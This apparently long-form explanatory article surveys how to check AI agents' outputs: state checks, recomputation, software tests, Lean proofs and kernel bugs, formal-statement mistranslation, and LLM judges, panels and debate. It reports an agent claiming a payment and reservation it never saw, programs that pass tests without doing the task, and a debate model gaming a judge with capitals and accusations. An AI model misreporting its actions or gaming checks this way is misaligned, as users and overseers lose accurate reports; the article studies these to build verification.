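The check should come before the agent's next action. In one of Baek and colleagues' tests, an agent booking flights clicked "Pay" and didn't look at the next page. It then wrote that it could see a payment confirmation, although the browser still showed the payment form. Later it claimed to see reservation details that never appeared, and it entered two flights in a real calendar as confirmed. Checking the page after the first click would have stopped this. *ToolGate* (2026) builds this kind of check into the agent's loop, so that a tool's result enters the trusted record only after it passes its postcondition.

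These checks target a very common failure. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) tested agents on office tasks with real calendars, notes, reminders and email. In 95.4% of failed runs, the agent left out a change to one of these tools, made it incompletely or made it in the wrong place, often after producing plausible text.

A state check covers only what the system stores. Northfield's database can show that the company recorded a refund, but confirming that the money arrived requires the bank's records. In 30 of the 507 business cases, the test also had to check the agent's final message, because the database couldn't show whether the agent had told the customer what the task required.

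## Checking by recomputation, tests and formal proof

Looking up a refund in a database gives a result that doesn't depend on a language model's opinion or an agent's confident wording. The same is true of rerunning a calculation, running software tests and checking a formal proof. But each check establishes less than the word "verified" suggests, so a developer needs to know exactly what a pass guarantees.

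### Rerunning a calculation

A script that checks the 15% in the Northfield report recomputes it from the two revenue figures. If the result matches, the percentage follows from those inputs by the script's formula, but the inputs may still be wrong. If the filing counts the $30 million in unshipped orders as revenue, revenue grew by only 7.5%, but the 15% will still pass the check.

The formula may also be wrong, especially if the agent that did the calculation also wrote the script, because it can make the same mistake in both. Rerunning the agent's own code is an even weaker check, since it shows only that the code gives the same result twice.

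*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a system in which accurate recomputation didn't help. A language model split mathematics problems into parts, and a program built on algebra software checked them. The program had judged all 42 of its own test cases correctly. On a set of 20 problems, the full system solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 each time. Most of the trouble came from how the model split the problems, since the program could only check the parts it received. The experiment is small, but a pipeline where an agent decides what to send to the calculator has the same weakness.

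### Confirming answers and finding all of them

Substituting an agent's answer back into an equation can confirm that the answer is correct, but it can't reveal missing solutions because it tests only the values the agent supplies. For example, if an agent solves *x*² = 2*x* and answers only *x* = 2, the check passes even though *x* = 0 is also a solution. Yin's system missed a solution this way on a problem whose true answers were 0 and 2. It proposed only 2, and the substitution check accepted it.

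Yin calls this the completeness blind spot. An answer is correct if every value it proposes satisfies the condition, and complete if it includes every value that does. Neither property implies the other. Substituting more values can expose a missing solution but can't prove that none is missing. To prove that, the checker needs a method that finds the whole set of solutions, so it can compare that set with the agent's answer.

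Yin uses this distinction in a scale that ranks checks by what their verdict rests on and what it guarantees.

| Level | What the verdict rests on | What acceptance guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's word | Nothing | A reviewer agent approves the report |
| L1 | A fixed rule taken from the problem or the code | The output fits the rule | A script recomputes the 15% |
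| L2 | An independent source of truth | The proposed answers are correct | A program compares an answer with a known right one |
| L3 | A method that can fully decide one property | No answer is missing, within a stated domain | A solver finds every solution of *x*² = 2*x* |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, for a whole class of properties | A proof checker such as Lean's |
| L5 | A method that decides everything | Completeness for any property | Impossible |

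A second model's approval stays at L0 because both models may make the same errors. The level describes the kind of guarantee, not how often the verdict is right. Claims about the world can't go above L2. For example, a program can confirm that the report lists every lawsuit in Northfield's filing, but not that nobody else has sued the company.

The scale is one author's proposal, and language models that applied it independently agreed only moderately with Yin's ratings. Its most useful feature is that it rates each claim separately, so a system can be at L4 for "this theorem has a proof" and at L0 for "this theorem answers the user's question".

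### Running software tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected output. A pass guarantees the right output for that input, under the conditions of the test. Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that computes growth from any two revenue figures, and the only test checks that 400 and 460 give 0.15. All three programs in the table pass it.

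| Program | Result for 400 and 460 | Result for 500 and 550 |
|---|---|---|
| (new − old) / old | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| (new − old) / 400 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Always return 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The last program passes the test without doing the task. A second test, using 500 and 550, exposes both faulty programs, but even the correct formula can go wrong on inputs that neither test covers. If the earlier figure is zero, the program divides by zero. If it is used for profits, a change from a loss of $10 million to a profit of $5 million comes out as a fall of 150%.

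Training a model to pass weak tests can encourage such programs. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, this training made a small model's wrong programs more convincing to evaluators but barely improved its code.

Yin reports a case in which a type checker (a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data, such as text where a number belongs) found an error that tests had missed. The model that made the error had passed the tests for all 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. Yin then gave it six harder problems, and the error was in one of its solutions. The model fixed the error in one round after receiving the type checker's messages. This single case doesn't show how common such errors are.

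A coding agent shouldn't be able to edit the tests that decide whether it has succeeded, and the developer should keep some of them hidden from it. Tests written by a model also need checking. Yin notes that Meta's TestGen-LLM, a tool that generates software tests, filters its own output. Weak tests do more harm when a developer generates many programs and keeps whichever one passes.

### When a model interprets the tool's report

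A tool can lose part of its value when a language model reads its output and gives the final verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) measured this for static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. The study used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each containing a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. Models had to decide whether each function was vulnerable, with or without notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, and others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

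True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, which could be chance. False assurances did much more harm than false alarms, lowering the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it in the code. When a note described a check as present, the models rarely looked for it.

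Instructing the model to treat assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain disappeared on new data. It worked better to have a separate model call compare each note with the code, then show the auditing model which notes had failed that check. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

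The models received each function in isolation, so an agent that can explore a whole project might behave differently. Still, when a tool's result settles a claim, the scaffolding should act on that result directly. If a test fails, the pipeline should stop without waiting for a model's summary of the failure.

### How a proof checker works

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, whereas tests cover only the chosen ones. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians use Lean more than any other language to write formal proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts or rejects each proof.

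*Lean*, a presentation by the language's creator, Leonardo de Moura, includes an example of proof checking. A number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = 2*k* + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, a user supplies *k* = 1, and Lean's kernel confirms that 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. If the user supplies *k* = 2, the result is 5 and the kernel rejects the proof.

The presentation also proves that the square of every odd number is odd. If *n* = 2*k* + 1, then *n*² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k) + 1, which has the same form as *n*, with 2*k*² + 2*k* in place of *k*. Once the kernel accepts this theorem, any later proof can use it in a single step, for example to conclude that 9 is odd because 3 is.

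Long proofs work the same way. Each step applies a fixed rule of logic or a theorem that the kernel has already accepted, and the kernel checks that step separately from the overall plan. A longer proof takes more computing time but doesn't need a more complicated kernel. The software that finds the proof, which may be an AI system, doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the kernel checks everything it produces.

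Checking a formal proof can take considerable computing time and memory. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI had written in 11 days. According to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, the author's computer ran out of memory while checking it, and Anthropic had to lend the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

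If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms that the proof uses. A reader therefore has to check those axioms, which Lean can list, because someone could add one that assumes the conclusion. The proof must also not contain the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap to fill in later.

### Errors in the kernel

The guarantee also depends on the kernel having no relevant bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd.

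The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition, and the disproof exploited this. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

After this incident, Paulson, who developed the rival system Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that independent checkers add little. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several. A researcher at OpenAI had used AI to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes, and nanoda caught all those the search found. Although these mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from proofs that anyone relied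 on, they show that a second checker can help if it is up to date.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that Lean now includes. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Some risk remains because Lean's official kernel checked that proof and a compiler bug could still cause errors. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised the AI that wrote this kernel, reports not yet having seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

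### Proving the wrong statement

A flawless kernel can still accept a proof of a statement that nobody meant to prove. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose an agent has to prove that there are infinitely many of them. It could write the statement in either of these forms:

> For every *N* there is a *p* greater than *N* such that *p* is prime **and** *p* + 2 is prime.
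>
> For every *N* there is a *p* greater than *N* such that **if** *p* is prime, **then** *p* + 2 is prime.

The version with "and" is correct. The similar-looking version with "if" is wrong because an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so any *p* that isn't prime will satisfy it. The agent can choose *p* = 2*N* + 4, which is never prime because it is even and greater than 2. Lean will accept this short proof because it is valid for the statement as written, even though it has nothing to do with twin primes.

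Other mistranslations make a statement false. Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 gives a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, so someone will probably notice the mistake. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous because the proof succeeds and doesn't reveal them.

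A successful proof can occasionally be evidence that the translation is correct. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena Project reports having met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense for a complete list, because a wrong entry would probably make the theorem false, but a proof wouldn't help in the same way with the twin primes.

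### Checking the translation

The most direct method is for an expert to read the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Trying simple values such as 0 also catches some mistakes, including the one in the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Another method is to have a model translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that back-translation can hide errors. Given the faulty twin-prime statement, a model might well write "there are infinitely many twin primes", because the statement resembles that familiar conjecture. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a stricter version, which translates the ordinary-language result into formal language again and tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This can expose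 a translation that changes between attempts, but not an error that appears in both.

In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) match individual phrases instead of judging the whole statement at once. For the twin primes statement, the checker would have to link the word "and" to a symbol that means "if … then", which makes the mismatch easier to see.

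*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) checks a translation by testing what it implies. For example, the correct twin-prime statement implies in one step that there is a pair above 10^1,000, and the faulty one doesn't. The method generates such consequences and uses Lean to check whether they follow. It caught 89.6% of mistranslations in the paper's test set, compared with 63.3% for language models used as judges, and wrongly flagged 3% of good translations.

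However, the method has a logical weakness. Any two provable theorems imply each other, because each is true regardless of the other. The test can tell them apart only because its limit of 30 seconds per question is long enough for short derivations but too short to prove a hard theorem from scratch. The test will become less reliable as automated provers improve.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match its written argument. The formal theorem still has a valid proof, but a mathematician who borrows a step from the written version can't assume that Lean has checked it.

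### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

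About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but according to the Xena Project, none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is only weak evidence that manuscripts with code are more reliable, because all three failures came from one mistake, which could easily have fallen by chance among the more than half of manuscripts without code. A better reason to expect Lean to help is that its kernel would normally have rejected the step with the wrong sign if someone had formalized the faulty argument.

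A manuscript can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena Project found about 38 (13%) for which the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did so. For example, Manuscript 194 announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the manuscript.

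Xena Project recommends checking several things before relying on such code, starting with whether the formal statement matches the written one and whether the code compiles. By 12 November, nobody had systematically done these checks for many of OpenAI's manuscripts. The small website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied them to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. An agent that reports a formal proof should therefore include the exact statement the kernel accepted, so that readers can compare it with the claim in the text.

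## Using language models to check language models

Most claims in an agent's report have no formal statement that Lean could check, and the filing or database that would settle them isn't always available. In these cases, developers often ask a language model whether a claim is true. The model's approval is an opinion rather than an observation, and how strong it is as evidence depends largely on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the one that wrote the claim.

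Suppose a pipeline must keep or cut the sentence "Northfield employs about 1,200 people", and nobody can open Northfield's filing. A developer can use language models to check the sentence in five ways.

| Method | Signal | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | How much a model's answers vary | A wrong answer that the model gives every time |
| Self-critique | Whether the model accepts its own answer on a second look | Errors that come from a gap in its own knowledge |
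| Separate judge | Whether another model accepts the answer | Errors that both models make |
| Panel | The majority verdict of several models | Errors that most of them make |
| Debate | The objections that one model raises against another's answer | Errors that the critic misses, or that the judge dismisses |

### Comparing repeated answers

A model that invents a headcount will often invent a different one next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a detector with three steps:

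1. The model answers the same question several times (ten in most of their tests), with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "1,200 people" and "a workforce of 1,200" do.
3. The program computes the semantic entropy. In the simplest version this is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of the answers in each group.

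If all ten answers give 1,200, the entropy is 0. If five give 1,200, three give 900 and two give 2,000, it is about 1.03. If all ten differ, it reaches its maximum of 2.30. The developer picks a threshold above which the agent abstains or looks for a source.

One of the models in the study answered "Portugal" every time when asked which country has fado as its national music, but described a different function each time when asked what the protein STARD10 does. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, where guessing scores 0.5. A version that treated every new wording as a new answer scored 0.69. Grouping by meaning can also fail, as when the program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and raised a false alarm about a correct date.

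The method can't detect a false answer that a model gives consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked three times what sport Masahito Noto plays and answered "baseball" each time, although Noto is a footballer. The researchers tested four small models on three sets of questions. Depending on the model and the set, 16% to 77% of the hallucinations were wrong answers that largely repeated across the three attempts. Disagreement between answers was useless for finding these errors, which is nearly true by definition because the researchers had selected them for agreement. But the errors were still harder to detect than others when the researchers used measures of variation that weren't part of the selection.

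*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition of a stable error, requiring 15 further answers to all match the original wrong one. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on stable ones. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate these errors as safer than correct answers. That can happen because stable errors don't vary, while correct answers sometimes vary a little.

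In these tests, larger models made far fewer errors that changed between attempts, but about as many that stayed the same, so this method could not detect a larger share of their errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small Llama model gave identical answers in all ten attempts for about 12% of its hallucinations. It proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, which may help somewhat.

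In a pipeline, shared input can also lead an agent to give the same false answer on every run. If the researcher agent copied Northfield's revenue from the wrong column, the analyst agent could read those notes ten times and report the same wrong figure each time.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

In self-critique, a model reads the question and its own answer, lists any errors, and then revises the answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) instructs the model to fix any errors it listed and otherwise keep its original reasoning. In a shorter variant, the model is only asked whether the answer is true, and the probability of the word "True" is used as a confidence score.

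Tan and colleagues tested the shorter variant and semantic entropy on the same errors. The shorter variant did better than semantic entropy on stable errors in seven of eight comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, but worse on varying errors in all eight. Developers who can run both therefore have some reason to combine them, although neither is reliable on stable errors.

A model may be able to catch an error it has just made, because recognising a right answer can be easier than producing one. For example, checking a finished Sudoku grid only requires looking at each row, column and box, whereas solving the puzzle takes a long search. This advantage is less obviously true of facts, which involve no such search.

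### Recognising facts before recalling them

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied this difference, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. They trained two models from each of four open families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. The training text stated 150 invented facts, which the models couldn't have learned earlier. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then asked each model either to name the cure or to say whether a proposed cure was right.

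Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could recall them. With more training, recall usually caught up with recognition. After further training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

They also replaced the original answers in the training text with new ones. The models soon gave only the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the old and the new. The text never stated that the old answer was now wrong, and real updates rarely do either.

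Commercial models show similar patterns. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. By the odds calculation used earlier for judges, its approval multiplies the odds that a score is right by 0.80/0.12, or about 6.7. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent, it accepts only the right score in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%. In the remaining cases it accepts both scores or neither.

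The comparison between recall and recognition is a little unfair, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on a basketball score. But an approval that multiplies the odds by 6.7 is still useful evidence.

A more practical worry is that a judge may accept outdated facts. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a given song had held a given place in the American charts in a given week. The models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that place in a neighbouring week. A judge without the filing could similarly approve both $400 million and $460 million as Northfield's current revenue. A claim that goes to a judge should therefore include its date, preferably with a dated source.

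### What training has changed

The best-known evidence against self-critique is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). According to the summary in *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 paper found that models without special training couldn't reliably detect errors in their own reasoning. Researchers have since trained models to detect such errors.

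In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models on mathematics problems with known answers. They rewarded one version of each model for solving the problems and another only for correctly judging its own solutions. Both versions then judged solutions written by a different model. The table shows how often each was right.

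| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to solve problems did not reliably make them better judges. They improved at all three model sizes when trained to judge, though for the largest model this worked barely better than training it to solve problems. The models trained to judge also solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, and did so with shorter reasoning.

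A common way to train a model without an answer key is to treat the majority answer from many attempts as correct, but the model then learns to repeat its own most frequent errors, which Pan and colleagues call the "consensus trap". In one run trained this way, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%. Pan and colleagues also have the model check the reasoning behind the majority answer, and they drop a problem from training if most of these checks fail.

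Training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at checking its own solutions to one set of mathematics problems from 54.0% to 86.5%. The effect on its final answers was smaller. Averaged over four test sets, revising answers after a check raised the trained model's accuracy from 43.8% to 45.8%, a gain of 2.0 points, compared with 0.8 points before training. On graduate-level science questions, the trained model judged its own answers correctly only 58.4% of the time.

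The claim that models can't check their own reasoning is therefore out of date, at least for mathematics and for models trained to check their work. This doesn't help much with Northfield's headcount. A model can find an algebra mistake by repeating the steps, but it has no steps to repeat for a headcount it never learned.

### Same model, same family, different family

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 models and nine sets of tasks, including Sudoku, mathematics, science questions and general knowledge. One model solves a problem and a second, the verifier, accepts the solution or rejects it, in which case the first model tries again.

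"Verifier gain" measures the benefit of a verifier as the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems, and a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier accepts 54 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so 73% of accepted solutions are right and the gain is 13 points. Lowering the rate of false accepts from 50% to 20% would raise the gain to 27 points.

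Models gained least from checking their own solutions, more from a verifier in the same family (for example, another size of Llama), and most from a verifier in a different family. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves, and they were more likely to accept wrong solutions that they or models in the same family had written. Even across families, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when the verifier and the solver tended to write similar solutions.

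Part of the explanation may be that newer models already check themselves while answering, which leaves few errors that another check by the same model would catch. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in today's leading systems.

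Verification brought larger gains on logic and mathematics than on factual questions, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it. This seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models recognise facts more easily than they recall them. The results probably differ because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, while Lu and colleagues' verifiers had to judge mistakes that a model had made. A wrong figure such as "1,200 employees" is plausible to the model that produced it, so it is harder for that model to reject than a wrong figure someone else picked. If this is right, the generation-verification gap is a better argument for checking another model's claims than for self-critique.

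### How often two models miss the same error

A separate judge helps only when it catches errors that the first model or checker missed. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of false claims. Let *m* be that miss rate and φ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same claims. The share of false claims that both miss is:

> joint miss rate = *m*² + φ × *m*(1 − *m*)

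For *m* = 0.2 this is 0.04 + 0.16φ. The table also shows false alarms, assuming that each checker wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, that these errors have the same correlation, and that the pipeline drops a claim if either checker rejects it.

| Correlation | False claims that both miss | True claims that the pipeline drops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 10% |

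If one checker misses 20 out of 100 false claims, a second checker with the same miss rate will catch 16 of those 20 if its errors are independent of the first's, but only 8 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, the two checkers together would miss 12% of false claims, three times the 4% a developer would expect from multiplying 20% by 20%.

Several studies suggest that the correlation between models' errors is far from zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some wrong options are more tempting than others,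 so even unrelated people would agree more often than chance. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

A judge model that grades answers by comparing them with its own approves a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and rejects a right answer to any question it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

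Tan and colleagues' results look more encouraging. A larger Llama model made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions on which a Qwen model made a stable error. But that figure includes questions that the Llama model answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can catch many errors and still tend to repeat the first model's answer when it is also wrong.

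In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, while Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The model correlations probably overstate how much the models have in common, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who said 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The correlations therefore shouldn't go straight into the formula above, but they are a good reason not to treat agreement between three such models as three separate confirmations.

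A checker with a different design can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary LLM judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They took the errors that one decision model, Jev, made with the most confidence and gave the same items to three recent language models. The language models repeated Jev's error in 96.0% of the 252 resulting verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

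Here an "error" means a disagreement with human ratings of things like essays and chatbot replies. Raters disagreed with each other on most of Jev's confident errors that had several ratings, so some of these verdicts may be defensible. Sending a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. It did save money, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much to run.

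### Panels of judges

A majority vote gets more accurate as a panel grows if the members' errors are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs supported the other, contradicted it or did neither, a task close to checking a claim against a source. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct.

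The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

> effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

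Panels are still useful in two ways. They protect a developer who doesn't know which judge is best from choosing a weak one, since the average member in Kohli's main test was right on only about 67.5% of the pairs. Agreement also helps identify the verdicts that are more likely to be right. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is much better than 72% but still means that about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong.

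Running the same model several times adds little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries of copies of one Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and going from one juror to five raised a small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing model families under the same prompt did not make the errors independent either. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, which would limit a panel of any size to the equivalent of 1.4 to 2 independent votes.

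### Debate

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides. The judge gets specific objections to examine, which may be easier than finding errors unaided. For Northfield, the attacking model might point out that the only source for the 1,200 employees is an undated directory entry.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems, using judges weaker than the debaters, against a baseline in which the judge heard no critic. Debate significantly improved the verdicts in three of five combinations of models. It worked when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge verified what the critic wrote. In the other two, adding a critic made the judge check far less for itself, and debate had no effect.

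A single independent critique produced most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that in debates used for training, a deliberately weakened judge did better when the first model could reply to the critic. The experiments differ in several ways, including whether the models learned from the judge's verdicts, so they don't establish a general rule about rebuttals.

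The training experiment also shows how a debate can go wrong. The critic easily swayed the weakened judge, and the model defending its answer then learned to write rebuttals in bold type and capital letters, with accusations against the critic. Advani's judges had the same weakness, since they relied on an agent's confident closing message. People may judge debates better than weak models do, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

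For most pipelines, one critique followed by one verdict is a sensible starting point. The judge should be given whatever the critic cites and told to check it.

### When a second model is worth adding

A second model is probably most useful as a checker when it has different evidence from the first. For example, a reviewer agent that opens the original filing can catch a copying error in the researcher agent's notes, even if both agents run on the same model, because it doesn't rely on the copied number.

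A second model with different training also helps, particularly if it is stronger. Tan and colleagues built a detector that looks for stable errors in a model's internal activity while it processes an answer. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the detector had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding signals from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.879, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it only to 0.845. The method requires access to both models' internals and a set of labelled answers. Developers who use models through a paid service can still choose a judge from another model family, then use known false claims to measure how often it and the first checker miss the same ones.

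The third option is to ask the judge a narrower question. It can answer "Does this page give the number of employees for the whole company, and for what date?" just by reading the page, whereas "Is this report accurate?" requires it to pick out the claims, remember the facts and decide what counts as accurate. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector also benefited from specific instructions. A narrow question makes the judge's mistakes easier to find too, because a person can look at the page and answer the same question.

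A reviewing model with similar training, given the same notes and the same broad question, is unlikely to catch much that the first model missed. In that case, the developer would do better to spend the money on getting the filing.

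## How a false claim travels down a chain of agents

If Northfield's researcher agent copies the wrong revenue figure, anyone with the filing can find the mistake by comparing two numbers. The mistake becomes harder to find once the analyst agent computes a growth rate from that figure and the writer agent explains the growth, and the final report may not even include the figure. Two studies from 2026 followed errors down such chains and got apparently opposite results. Errors became harder to detect in one study, while the measured level of hallucination fell in the other. Much of this difference comes from what each agent received, which also affects where a developer should put the checks.

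### From a wrong number to an approved paragraph

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain with the same four roles as the Northfield pipeline. The researcher agent works from American company filings, the writer agent produces 300 to 500 words of prose, and the reviewer agent checks it only for internal consistency. Every agent after the researcher receives only the previous agent's text, so it never sees a filing.

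In one example, Boeing's true cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's notes give $71.2 billion.

| Agent | What happens to the error |
|---|---|
| Researcher | States that the cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion |
| Analyst | Computes a rise of 8.3% from the previous year |
| Writer | Describes "significant cost headwinds" that reflect supply chain disruptions |
| Reviewer | Approves a "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning" |

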